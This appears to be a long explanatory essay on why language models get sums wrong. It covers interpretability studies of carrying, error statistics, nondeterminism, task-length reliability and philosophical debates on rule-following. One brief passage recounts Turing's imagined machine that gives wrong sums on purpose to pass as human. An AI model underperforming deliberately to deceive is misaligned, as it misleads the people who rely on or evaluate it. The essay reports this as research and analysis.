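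Even if a probe can read a carry from the activations, the model may not use it to write its answer. Wen and colleagues tested this by shifting the activations from a typical "4" with a carry of 1 towards a typical "5" with a carry of 2. The output changed from 4 to 5, and a smaller shift was enough when the carry quantity was close to the threshold. But they did this in the last layer, just before the model outputs a digit, where a shift towards 5 might change the answer even if it had little to do with carrying.

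Dalton ran a harder test on Olmo-3-7B, where probes can also read the carries. He took pairs of sums that differed in one incoming carry and tried to swap that carry inside the model. A swap counted as a success only if the answer changed exactly as the new carry required, with every other digit intact. One method succeeded in 8 of 64 cases with the fully trained model and in 1 of 64 with a version from earlier in training. Another method, which copied over whole activations, never succeeded. Dalton notes that the carry may be spread across the network, or that he may have intervened in the wrong places.

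Noisy rounding thus describes well where several small models go wrong in addition, but it is less certain that they actually calculate a carry quantity and round it.

### Dials and rules of thumb

Besides carrying, a model has to know basic sums such as 7 + 5 = 12. Earlier research looked at how models add numbers small enough to fit into one token. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models released between 2021 and 2024 on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1-8B 98.0%.

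Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number partly as a position on a line and partly as positions on four dials, which complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 units. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like a coiled spring, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix. To add two numbers, the model in effect turns the dials.

One example is 36 + 59. On the dial that turns every 10 units, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 points to 216 degrees and 59 to 324. These add up to 540 degrees, or one full turn plus 180 degrees, and 180 degrees stands for a last digit of 5. On the dial that turns every 100 units, each unit is only 3.6 degrees, and the two numbers add up to 342 degrees, which stands for 95. A slightly inaccurate reading of this dial might leave 94, 95 and 96 all possible, but only 95 has the last digit shown on the other dial. Anthropic describes a similar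 process for the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with one path for the rough size and another for the last digit.

To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with a different first number, then replaced its internal representation of that number with their fitted helix for the original number. This pushed the output back towards the original answer almost as strongly as restoring the original number's real activations did. They couldn't work out exactly how the model combines two helices into a third. The helix explained less about some other tasks, including whole-number division.

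*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes how language models do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". On this view, individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result between 4 and 6, and each makes certain answers more likely. Each heuristic is unreliable, but together they usually make the correct answer the most likely.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many important neurons in GPT-J respond in repeating cycles as the sum of the two numbers increases. A neuron that responds whenever an answer ends in 5 fits both accounts, because it acts as a rule of thumb and also tracks the dial that turns every 10 units. On either account, a model can get a sum wrong because many small contributions add up slightly in favour of the wrong number, whereas a pupil's bug can come from one missing rule. The dials are also evidence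 against the strongest form of Marcus's claim that language models never learn an algorithm, since turning them is a general method, even if these models carry it out imprecisely.

Both studies concern answers that fit into a single token, so they don't explain how a model passes carries between tokens, a step the models in *AI-rithmetic* often got wrong.

### Multiplication

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found in *Close enough?* that noisy carries don't also explain errors in long multiplication, even though it ends with an addition. They gave five small open models 16,991 products, from one digit by one digit up to three by four, and had them answer directly. For two-digit by two-digit products in Qwen3.5-2B, the best version of the noisy carry formula fitted the error rates worse than a flat line.

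Carries in multiplication are much larger, which may be part of the reason. When three numbers are added, the carry is always below 3, but in 99 × 99 it reaches 17. The model also has to calculate several partial products and add them up, so errors from different steps can mix together. Carries still mattered, since the models were generally more accurate on products that needed none.

Bolton and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen3.5-2B. Of its 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7% had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even). Random wrong digits would match about 44% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. If the correct tens digit was 9, for example, the model was much more likely to write 7 or 5 than 8. In the highest columns of the largest products, this pattern gave way to off-by-one errors, like those in addition.

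The dials suggest a possible reason. A digit is determined by its parity (whether it is odd or even) and its remainder when divided by 5. If a model gets the parity right but the remainder wrong, it will write a wrong digit of the right parity. Bolton and colleagues similarly propose that the model tracks parity more reliably than the exact digit, but they haven't yet tested this inside the model.

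The pattern was much weaker in two related models. Parity matched in 69.5% of wrong tens digits in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 67.9% in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. In Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, the rate was about chance. The way the models split numbers into tokens doesn't explain the difference, since Gemma also reads one digit at a time, and putting spaces between the digits for Llama had no effect.

Low accuracy alone doesn't remove the pattern. Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of three-digit by three-digit products right, but 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still had the correct parity. This counts against Bolton and colleagues' suggestion that Llama and Gemma, which got only 25.0% and 28.8% of products right, may be so inaccurate that many of their answers are close to guesses. The pattern seems to belong to one family of models, and perhaps mainly to one member of it.

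Misreading the question probably doesn't cause most of the errors language models make in multiplication. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that models given numbers as text, images or sound identified them correctly more than 99% of the time, even where their accuracy at multiplying them fell substantially. The models tended to split a product into parts, as people do when they work out 62 × 79 as 60 × 79 plus 2 × 79.

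Writing out the parts doesn't guarantee that a model will add them correctly. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) describes Qwen3-8B working through 62 × 79 step by step. It correctly wrote 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4,340, then added them to make 4,858 instead of 4,898. In the tens column, where 5 + 4 is 9, it wrote 5, which it may have copied from 558. The column was one short of a carry, but a wrong carry would have changed the hundreds digit, which the model got right. People make copying errors like this too. After further training on such problems, the model got this one right.

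### Newer models

Most of these results come from small models or models released in 2025 or earlier. The best models of 2026 make fewer errors when they can write out their working. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test, sanand0 (2025) gave models seven multiplications, five times each, ranging in difficulty from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30, and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10.

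A perfect score on 35 answers doesn't rule out occasional errors, since a model that got one product in twelve wrong would still have about a 5% chance of achieving it. The test also allowed working, so its results aren't comparable with those in *AI-rithmetic*. There seems to be no similar test of the large models released since June 2026.

Progress since 2025 is also hard to measure because the answer key for the original test, in May 2025, was wrong on the hardest multiplication. The programming language JavaScript had rounded the 18-digit product. No model passed that question, but a model that gave the correct answer may have been marked wrong.

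## Whether the errors of language models are random

People who call a language model's errors random may mean different things. An error is unpredictable if an observer can't say beforehand where it will occur or what the wrong answer will be. It is variable if it comes and goes when someone repeats the question. Errors at two steps are independent if an error at one doesn't change the chance of an error at the other. Each of these can be true without the other two.

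For much of a school year, a teacher could not predict the errors of the boy who wrote down the carry and dropped the units digit. But the boy would have given the same answer to the same problem again, so his errors were not variable, and a single wrong rule produced them all, so they were not independent.

Suppose a printer of multiplication tables misprints one entry in a hundred, and a misprint in one entry has no effect on the others. These errors are independent. But anyone who looks up a misprinted product twice will get the same wrong answer both times, and a reader with a list of the misprints can predict every one.

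Errors can also vary between attempts without being unpredictable or independent. A model that groups digits in threes may begin its answer to 4867 + 3135 with 800 on one attempt and 799 on another. But computers usually sample with a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random, so an engineer who knows the seed can predict the choice. The errors in the digits aren't independent either, because a single draw of 799 makes all of the first three digits wrong.

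### Why the same question can get different answers

Most of the variation between attempts comes from sampling, which developers control with a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so the same question should get the same answer. In practice, commercial services still give different answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes this to how computers add.

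Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is rounded from 1,253.4 to 1,250. Thinking Machines added eight numbers whose exact total is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently depending on how busy the service is. The service runs several people's requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many people are using it. The software divides up long additions differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this tiny difference can change which one is more probable. People often attribute the variation to the many processors on a graphics chip finishing their work in an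 unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines repeated the same large calculation 1,000 times on one chip, the results were identical.

Such an error is variable and unpredictable to the user, but the operator could reproduce it by running the same batch again. Programmers can prevent it by making the software add numbers in the same order for every batch size.

### Bias and variance

Researchers measure how variable a model's errors are by asking it the same question many times and splitting its error into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all 100 attempts, all of its error is bias. If it is right in 60 attempts and gives many different wrong answers in the other 40, most of its error is variance.

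One way to calculate the two parts uses the Brier score. Write each attempt as a list with a 1 for the answer the model gave and a 0 for every other possible answer, then average the lists. Bias² is the squared distance between this average and the list for the correct answer. Variance is the average squared distance between the individual lists and their average. The two add up to the total:

error = bias² + variance.

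Suppose the 40 scattered answers are all different. The average list then has 0.6 for the correct answer and 0.01 for each wrong one, so bias² is 0.4² + 40 × 0.01² = 0.164. A wrong attempt differs from the correct list in two places, so its error is 2. The average error is therefore 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and subtracting bias² leaves a variance of 0.636.

| 100 attempts at one question | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance's share |
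|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer every time | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Right 60 times, 40 different wrong answers | 0.164 | 0.636 | 0.8 | 79.5% |
| Right 70 times, the same wrong answer 30 times | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.6 | 70% |

The last row could describe a model that is given 4,867 + 3,135 and answers 8,002 seventy times and 7,002 thirty times. Variance makes up most of its error, although the wrong answer is always the same and anyone who knows about close carries could have predicted it. A high share of variance therefore means that a model errs on some attempts and not others, but its errors may still be predictable.

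### Longer reasoning and more variable errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to ask whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if all of the error repeats and 1 if none does.

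The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software repairs checked by automatic tests, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each, so some of the variance came from changes in the prompt.

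In all of these tasks, variance made up more of the error on questions that took the models longer to reason about. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared the longer half of the answers to each question with the shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more variable.

Even so, long reasoning may not cause the errors to vary. A model may write more on attempts where it switches between answers, and longer reasoning can include arguments for more of the possible answers. When Hägele and colleagues instead gave the models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and the share of error due to variance fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

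Model size had mixed effects. On easy general knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less variable than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance tended to rise with size, but the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate the steps of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, their bias fell faster than their variance.

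Averaging several answers reduced the variance but not the bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, as expected in theory. Averaging ten attempts from the model with 40 scattered answers would reduce its variance from 0.636 to about 0.064, but its bias² would still be 0.164. Averaging would not help the model that always gives the same wrong answer, because its answers have no variance.

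The measure has drawn criticism, partly because variance can make up a large share of a tiny error. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would count as highly incoherent although it almost never fails. The critique also argues that larger models were no more incoherent than smaller ones in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the "Hot Mess" paper, replied that incoherence has a complex relationship with model size but an "extremely robust" one with task length.

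The measure can also make a model look worse when it has improved. If a model gives only two answers to a question, variance's share of the error under the Brier score equals the model's accuracy. A model that went from 70% to 99% correct on 4,867 + 3,135 would therefore go from 70% to 99% error-incoherence on that sum.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* to how *The Hot Mess of AI* measures error. Its main results use logarithms of probabilities instead of the Brier score, and this version can count all of the error as variance whenever the most common answer is correct. Graham and colleagues report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same data.

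They add that a perfectly consistent model may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or the model has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions that avoid both problems and asked each model every question 20 times. The leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged only about 1.06 incompatible positions per question. Some of the variation in the safety questions may therefore not be error. This objection matters much less for sums, which have one reading and one right answer. But *The Hot Mess of AI* did not test long additions, so it is uncertain how far its results apply to them.

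### Multiplying small chances of error

Suppose each step of a calculation has a chance p of going wrong. The chance of getting the first step right is 1 − p. If errors are independent, the chance of getting two steps right is (1 − p)², and the chance of getting all n steps right is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01, this is 86% for 15 steps and 37% for 100 steps.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in lectures in 2023 that models that write one token at a time are bound to fail at long answers. His reasoning was that if each token has a fixed chance of making a correct answer impossible, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with its length. For an answer of 10,000 tokens to be right 99% of the time, the error rate would have to be about one in a million per token.

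The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. A model that writes out its working may notice a wrong step and correct it. When errors occur together, they also make fewer long calculations wrong than the formula predicts. Suppose half of a firm's clerks never make an error and the other half get 2% of columns wrong. The average error rate is still 1%, but the firm will get about 57% of its 100-column sums right instead of 37%, because the errors are concentrated in the sums done by half the clerks.

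### Errors that build up to a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli (2026) found in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that the formula for independent errors fits language models poorly on long, repetitive tasks. They propose that small inaccuracies build up inside the model and produce a wrong token only when their total crosses a threshold.

To write one digit of a sum, a model needs only a few of the tokens before it, such as the two digits in the column and the carry. It selects them through a mechanism called attention, which gives each earlier token a weight. Raju and Netrapalli assume that these weights are slightly off, so that irrelevant tokens also have a little influence. Longer sums contain more irrelevant tokens, so the total inaccuracy grows. But the model outputs whichever token is closest to its result, so a small inaccuracy doesn't cause an error.

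They describe the largest inaccuracy in an answer by q numbers, one for each direction in which the model could plausibly go wrong. Each number comes from a bell curve centred on zero, and the width of the curve grows in proportion to the length of the task, c. The answer is correct if the squares of these numbers add up to less than the square of the threshold. The chance of this is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

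where a is the accuracy and r is a noise rate, which is higher when the inaccuracies are large compared with the threshold. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and γ is the same integral stopped at the second value in the brackets. If q is 2, the formula simplifies to

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares this with independent errors for r = 0.001, with p set to 0.0132 so that the two formulas agree at a length of 30.

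| Length of task | Errors that build up to a threshold | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99% | 82% |
| 30 | 67% | 67% |
| 100 | 10% | 26% |

A model that follows the threshold formula looks almost perfect on short tasks, then gets worse quickly as the tasks get longer. Someone who tested it only up to length 15 would probably overestimate its accuracy at length 100.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with about 200,000 prompts. There were eight tasks:

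- reversing a list
- repeatedly multiplying a number and adding to it
- choosing the numbers in a list with the largest sum, without taking two neighbours
- writing out moves in the Tower of Hanoi
- ordinary addition
- addition by a prescribed method
- addition of binary numbers
- multiplying 7,869 by numbers of different lengths

The formula fitted nearly all the results well. In the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt gave the models a simple rule for each move, so they did not have to find a solution themselves. Their accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, following the predicted curve. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence that accumulated small errors, rather than a failure of reasoning, explain the collapse that the Apple researchers found.

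The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy changed erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. They wrote a new prompt that told it to split the numbers into digits, reverse them, add them in pairs and pass on the carries. The prompt avoided the word "addition" so that the model would not fall back on a method it had already learned. The formula then fitted the results, but the best fit had a q of 0.56, which is hard to interpret as a number of directions.

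The good fit doesn't show whether the small inaccuracies are independent. If they were, the width of the bell curve would grow with the square root of the length instead of in proportion to it. Raju and Netrapalli found that both versions fit about equally well, and they preferred the proportional one because its values of q were easier to interpret. Their results are still evidence against a fixed, independent chance of error at each token.

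The results are also compatible with those of Bie and colleagues, whose biased-coin model often predicted where the first close-carry error would fall. Most of the sums in that test were similar in length, and errors could be nearly independent within sums of one length even if each step is more likely to go wrong in longer sums.

The threshold formula, like the noisy carry of Wen and colleagues, describes variation between questions, not between attempts at the same question. It does not include temperature.

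### How people and AI agents fail at longer tasks

People also fail more often at longer tasks, but their success rate seems to drop more slowly. The main evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It gave 170 tasks in programming and related fields to people and to AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act in many steps. It measured each task's length by how long a person took to do it.

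In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. This is the formula for independent errors, with minutes as the steps. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would then succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. The tasks it can do 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it can do half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

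The human results did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so with a constant hazard they would succeed at about 0.4% of tasks that took 12 hours, which is eight times as long. They succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the pattern could come from pooling people of different ability. Pooling has this effect in the firm with two kinds of clerks. The careless clerks fail early, so the sums that are still correct after 50 columns mostly belong to the careful ones, and the average hazard falls although no clerk gets better.

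Hamilton (2026) reanalysed the data with a formula that lets the hazard change during a task. If h is the length of task with a 50% success rate, the chance of success at a task of length t is

(1/2)^((t/h)^k).

The hazard is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. It was between about 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values would mean for people and agents who all succeed at half of one-hour tasks.

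| Value of k | 10-minute task | 1-hour task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 89% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 (some leading models) | 79% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.37 (people) | 70% | 50% | 22% |

If people and the agents both succeeded half the time at tasks of a given length, people would do better than the agents at longer tasks and worse at shorter ones. In February 2026, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate.

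A falling hazard doesn't prove that agents or people become more reliable as they work. Some tasks are harder per minute than others, and agents tend to fail the hard ones early, so pooling tasks has the same effect as pooling clerks. Hamilton also points out that longer tasks tend to be more difficult, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate. Hamilton's formula fitted no better overall than METR's S-shaped curve, since each was the better fit for seven models. But according to Ord, the tasks that an agent can do 99% of the time are only a twentieth as long under Hamilton's formula as under METR's.

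The kind of task also matters. METR (2026) notes that all of its tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last for months require people to work together.

The comparison also depends heavily on how hard the human participants tried. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates how long a task would have to be before people did better than Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, based on METR's human results, but it falls to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

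## Whether a language model can make a slip

Suppose a clerk and a language model both add 4,867 and 3,135 and get 7,002 instead of 8,002. Some philosophers would say that only the clerk can have made a slip. They would argue that a slip departs from a rule the person accepts, and that a language model accepts no rules because it only continues text.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026), a paper that applies Ludwig Wittgenstein's philosophy to language models, similarly argues that a machine can match the regularities of arithmetic without following the rule of addition. On this view, following a rule means taking part in a practice in which other people can evaluate, correct and justify what one does.

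Researchers already use the word "slip" for models. Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, tested four models on long multiplication and two kinds of algebra problem, and report that "procedural slips" were the most frequent errors. By this they mean mistakes in copying, arithmetic or handling symbols, where the step shows no misunderstanding of a concept. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts errors in a similar way, and lists 135 in arithmetic and algebraic manipulation but only 32 in knowledge of concepts. (Misread problems and faulty logic were both more common.)

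These labels describe only the written steps, so they don't settle the dispute. One wrong product in an otherwise sound solution counts as a procedural error whether it came from a person, a model or a faulty calculator.

### What it takes to accept a rule

The first premise is hard to deny if "accepts" is meant in a weak sense. Few adults recite the rule for carrying as they add, and many would struggle to state it. But they accept the rule in that it guides what they do, and they would correct an answer that broke it.

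More demanding definitions are also hard to apply to people. The philosopher Paul Boghossian describes rule-following as behaviour caused by a state of accepting a rule, in a way that explains the behaviour and makes it rational. But Boghossian himself found a problem with this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. A person has to infer what a general rule requires in a particular sum. Making an inference is itself following a rule, so it needs a further inference, and so on without end. The philosopher Crispin Wright concluded that in the most basic cases people aren't really guided by anything.

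In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise agrees to every premise of an argument but never draws the conclusion. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* compares the tortoise to a reasoning model that someone is trying to correct, since the model may repeat the right principle and still not apply it. The story also shows why having a rule in words can't be enough for a person, who at some point has to just add.

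The second premise, that a model only continues text, accurately describes its output. But a clerk filling in a ledger only makes marks on paper, and we still ask how the clerk arrived at them. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* points out that a model certainly follows a rule in one sense, since it turns its input into numbers and multiplies them by huge matrices. The important question is whether this complicated rule amounts to a simple one, such as addition, when the input is a sum. The dials that researchers found in GPT-J suggest that it sometimes does, at least roughly.

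The premise is more persuasive as a claim about standards. If a model is trained only to predict text accurately, a wrong sum can meet that standard, because the most probable continuation of a struggling pupil's homework may well be another wrong answer. A model that writes that answer has done what its training rewarded, whereas a clerk who writes it has failed at the task. However, developers now also train models on problems with known answers and reward the correct ones. A wrong sum from such a model falls short of the standard used in training, although it remains unclear whether the model accepts that standard or was merely shaped by it.

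### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) thought that the opposite objection, that machines can't make mistakes, confused two kinds of mistake. A machine makes an error of functioning when a mechanical or electrical fault causes it to behave differently from how it was designed to. It makes an error of conclusion when its output has a meaning and is false. A machine with no faults could still make errors of conclusion, for example by repeatedly typing "0 = 1".

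When a model running on working hardware writes 7,002, it makes an error of conclusion. This is true even if the program drew an improbable token, because drawing tokens at random is part of the design. If a damaged memory chip had changed one of the numbers inside the network, the mistake would be an error of functioning.

Turing also gave a less artificial example, a machine that draws general conclusions from particular observations. We should expect any such method to give wrong results occasionally. A language model is in a similar position, since it learned to add from examples. Engineers designed the network and the training, but nobody wrote down the method of adding that resulted, so there is no blueprint for it that the model could fail to match.

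A slip doesn't require a malfunction, so a language model could make slips as well as have bugs. A person who slips fails to carry out a good procedure, while a pupil with a bug faithfully carries out a bad one. When a tired clerk adds wrongly, the clerk's brain is working as tired brains do. We still call the error a slip because we compare it with the procedure for addition, not with a specification of the brain. Similarly, a network whose chips all work can contain a procedure that usually works but that other activity in the network sometimes disturbs. We can therefore use Turing's distinction to classify the model's wrong sum without deciding whether it is a slip.

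Turing also described a machine that gets sums wrong on purpose. In his imitation game, an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by questioning both, and perfect arithmetic would reveal the machine. These deliberate mistakes would not be slips, since the machine would be carrying out its plan.

### Competence and performance

Slips fit better with a distinction Noam Chomsky drew in linguistics between competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, which is what the speaker produces. Someone may say "the reports that the manager wanted was late" because the last noun they said was the singular "manager". They still know how English plurals work, and the error comes from a lapse of memory.

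A clerk who knows how to add can in principle add numbers of any length, but will make mistakes in long sums and could never finish one with a billion digits. Similarly, a model might have learned addition and still get sums wrong because of limits on its precision or memory.

If we can blame every wrong answer on performance, no answer could count against competence. We therefore need some independent sign that performance is at fault.

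In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) propose a test of whether a system has learned the rule for addition. The rule is the same however long the numbers are, so a system that has learned it should either stay accurate beyond the lengths it trained on or get worse gradually as its memory or precision runs out. They report that models were almost perfect up to the longest numbers in their training, but that accuracy collapsed beyond them. They also tried six remedies from earlier research. Many of these extended the range, some by a lot, but accuracy still collapsed beyond the extended range.

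A steep fall in accuracy is by itself weak evidence of a gap in what a system has learned. In Raju and Netrapalli's model, accuracy also falls steeply without such a gap, once small inaccuracies add up to a threshold. But in Barman and colleagues' result, the fall happens just where the training examples stop, and there is no reason to expect accumulating noise to reach its threshold there.

But people also make errors on problems that differ from the examples they learned from. The pupils with Always-Borrow-Left had seen only two-column problems when they learned to borrow, and they went wrong on problems with three columns. Such an error is a bug rather than a slip, so Barman and colleagues' evidence suggests that models' errors on unfamiliar lengths are more like bugs too. Their evidence is much less informative about errors on sums of a familiar length, which a model usually gets right.

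### Kripke's problem

Talk of competence assumes there is a fact about which rule someone has learned. Saul Kripke questioned this assumption in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, using an example about addition.

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and you answer 125 when someone asks you for 68 + 57. A sceptic says you should have answered 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus". The quus of two numbers equals their sum if both are below 57, and is 5 otherwise. The sceptic agrees that 68 + 57 is 125, and denies only that you meant addition. Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus, so the sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant plus.

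The natural reply is that you were disposed to answer 125 all along, even though nobody had asked. Kripke has three objections:

- Your dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for you to take in before you die, so your dispositions also fit a function that agrees with addition up to that point and then departs from it.
- You may be disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who regularly goes wrong when he adds, and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions determine what he means, then he doesn't mean addition. He means a function like addition without the carrying, and 28 is the right answer.
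- A disposition is a fact about what you would answer, but a rule determines what you ought to answer.

The second objection matters most for slips. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic grants that we occasionally forget a carry, and asks what makes this a mistake. To call Smith's 28 an error, we must already have decided that he is trying to add. The programs that diagnosed pupils' bugs were built on a similar assumption, that a pupil was subtracting wrongly rather than correctly doing something else.

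Kripke made the same argument about machines. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) explains that every physical computer can break down, but that we can recognise a breakdown only if we assume we know which function the machine computes. Without that assumption, a calculator that gives 28 for 19 + 19 may be working correctly and computing a different function. The function seems to be addition because the calculator's makers built its circuits to add, but we then have to ask what they meant by "add".

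The problem therefore applies equally to individual people and individual models. *Asymmetric Communication* relies on this, since it cites Kripke for the claim that no fact about an isolated system determines what counts as going on correctly, and an isolated person is such a system too. Any difference between people and models would have to come from people's interactions with one another.

Kripke's own answer appeals to a community. We may say that someone means plus if their answers agree with ours in enough cases, and the community corrects those who deviate. If agreement were the only test, a model that gets nearly all short sums right would count as meaning plus. Barman and colleagues see a difference, however, because an ongoing practice of correction holds a speaker to a rule, whereas a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgments.

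People and language models do differ in how they are corrected, but the difference seems to be one of degree. Developers correct models during training, and users correct them in conversation, although a user's correction doesn't normally change the network itself. A pupil sitting an exam isn't corrected either until the teacher marks it. The pupil may differ from the model in being able to accept afterwards that the answer was wrong by a standard that already applied, and perhaps in feeling embarrassed about it. The philosopher Claudine Verheggen argues that standards of correctness depend on an awareness that one could be mistaken, and that only dealings with other people can ground this awareness. If she is right, a system must grasp that it may need correcting, as well as being open to correction by others.

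### Mistakes by one's own standard

Other philosophers try to find the mistake within the individual. Jared Warren suggests that a person means addition if they are stably disposed to give the sum in normal situations, when they are clear-headed and not drunk or exhausted. "Stably" means that wrong answers become vanishingly rare relative to right ones as the person does more sums.

Taken literally, this excludes a rested clerk who gets one column in a hundred wrong, year after year. Critics raise the deeper objection that a person who meant some function other than addition, and so answered wrongly whenever they gave the sum, would have the same disposition. The definition of "normal" could rule out such a person only by requiring that they mean addition.

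Normal conditions are even harder to identify for models. A model may get a sum wrong when it has to answer at once but right when it can write out the carries. One could call either situation normal, but the model counts as an adder only if we choose the second.

Jackman, in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic*, offers a more promising criterion, by which an answer is wrong if it doesn't fit with the rest of what the person would say. He thinks that everything a person is disposed to say helps determine what they mean, but that no single disposition does so alone. Someone who calls a distant raccoon a cat in poor light has made a mistake because the answer conflicts with a more entrenched disposition to call it a raccoon close up.

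This criterion doesn't require a mind, so we can apply it to a model. Suppose a model usually answers 8,002 to 4,867 + 3,135 but sometimes answers 7,002. It also writes that 7 + 5 is 12, that the 1 must be carried, and that 8,002 − 3,135 is 4,867. Then 7,002 conflicts with most of its other answers, and we can call it a mistake by the model's own standard. We would have much less reason to call it that if the model went wrong at every close carry and supported the result by every other method.

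Jackman's criterion also explains why a bug is an error even though the pupil follows it faithfully. A pupil who gets 216 for 352 − 168, and who knows that adding 168 should give back 352, has two conflicting habits and hasn't noticed the conflict.

Jackman developed the idea for speakers, and it doesn't address the view that a model's outputs have no meaning. But someone who holds that view can't consistently call 7,002 the model's wrong answer, only a string of digits that we read as wrong.

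### The case for noisy execution

The opposing view is that the clerk and the model each have a method that usually gives the right answer, but something sometimes interferes with carrying it out. This may be tiredness or a full memory for the clerk, and an imprecise estimate of a carry or too much irrelevant text for the model. If this is right, a system that has just got a sum wrong should often get it right when conditions are easier.

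Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) tested something like this in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They changed the numbers in 100 school word problems and collected the answers that contained arithmetic errors. They then gave each model the calculations it had got wrong, without the story. For example, a model might get 36 × 6 wrong in a problem about Jack's apples, then get it right when asked only for "36 × 6".

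Shrestha and colleagues report that models did much better on the isolated sums, but their results table doesn't show whether its fractions count the sums that stayed wrong or the ones that were corrected. On problems with numbers from 100 to 1,000, GPT-4o's figure is 20 out of 40, which is half either way. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the figure is 127 out of 1,480, so it corrected either 9% or 91% of its errors. The higher percentage fits their conclusion better.

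Another problem is that the experiment retested only sums that the models had missed, and almost any change of wording would probably lead them to get some of those right. To show that the story caused the errors, it would also have to retest in isolation the sums that the models got right in a story, and count how many they missed. The experiment does show that some of the errors don't come from an inability to do the sum.

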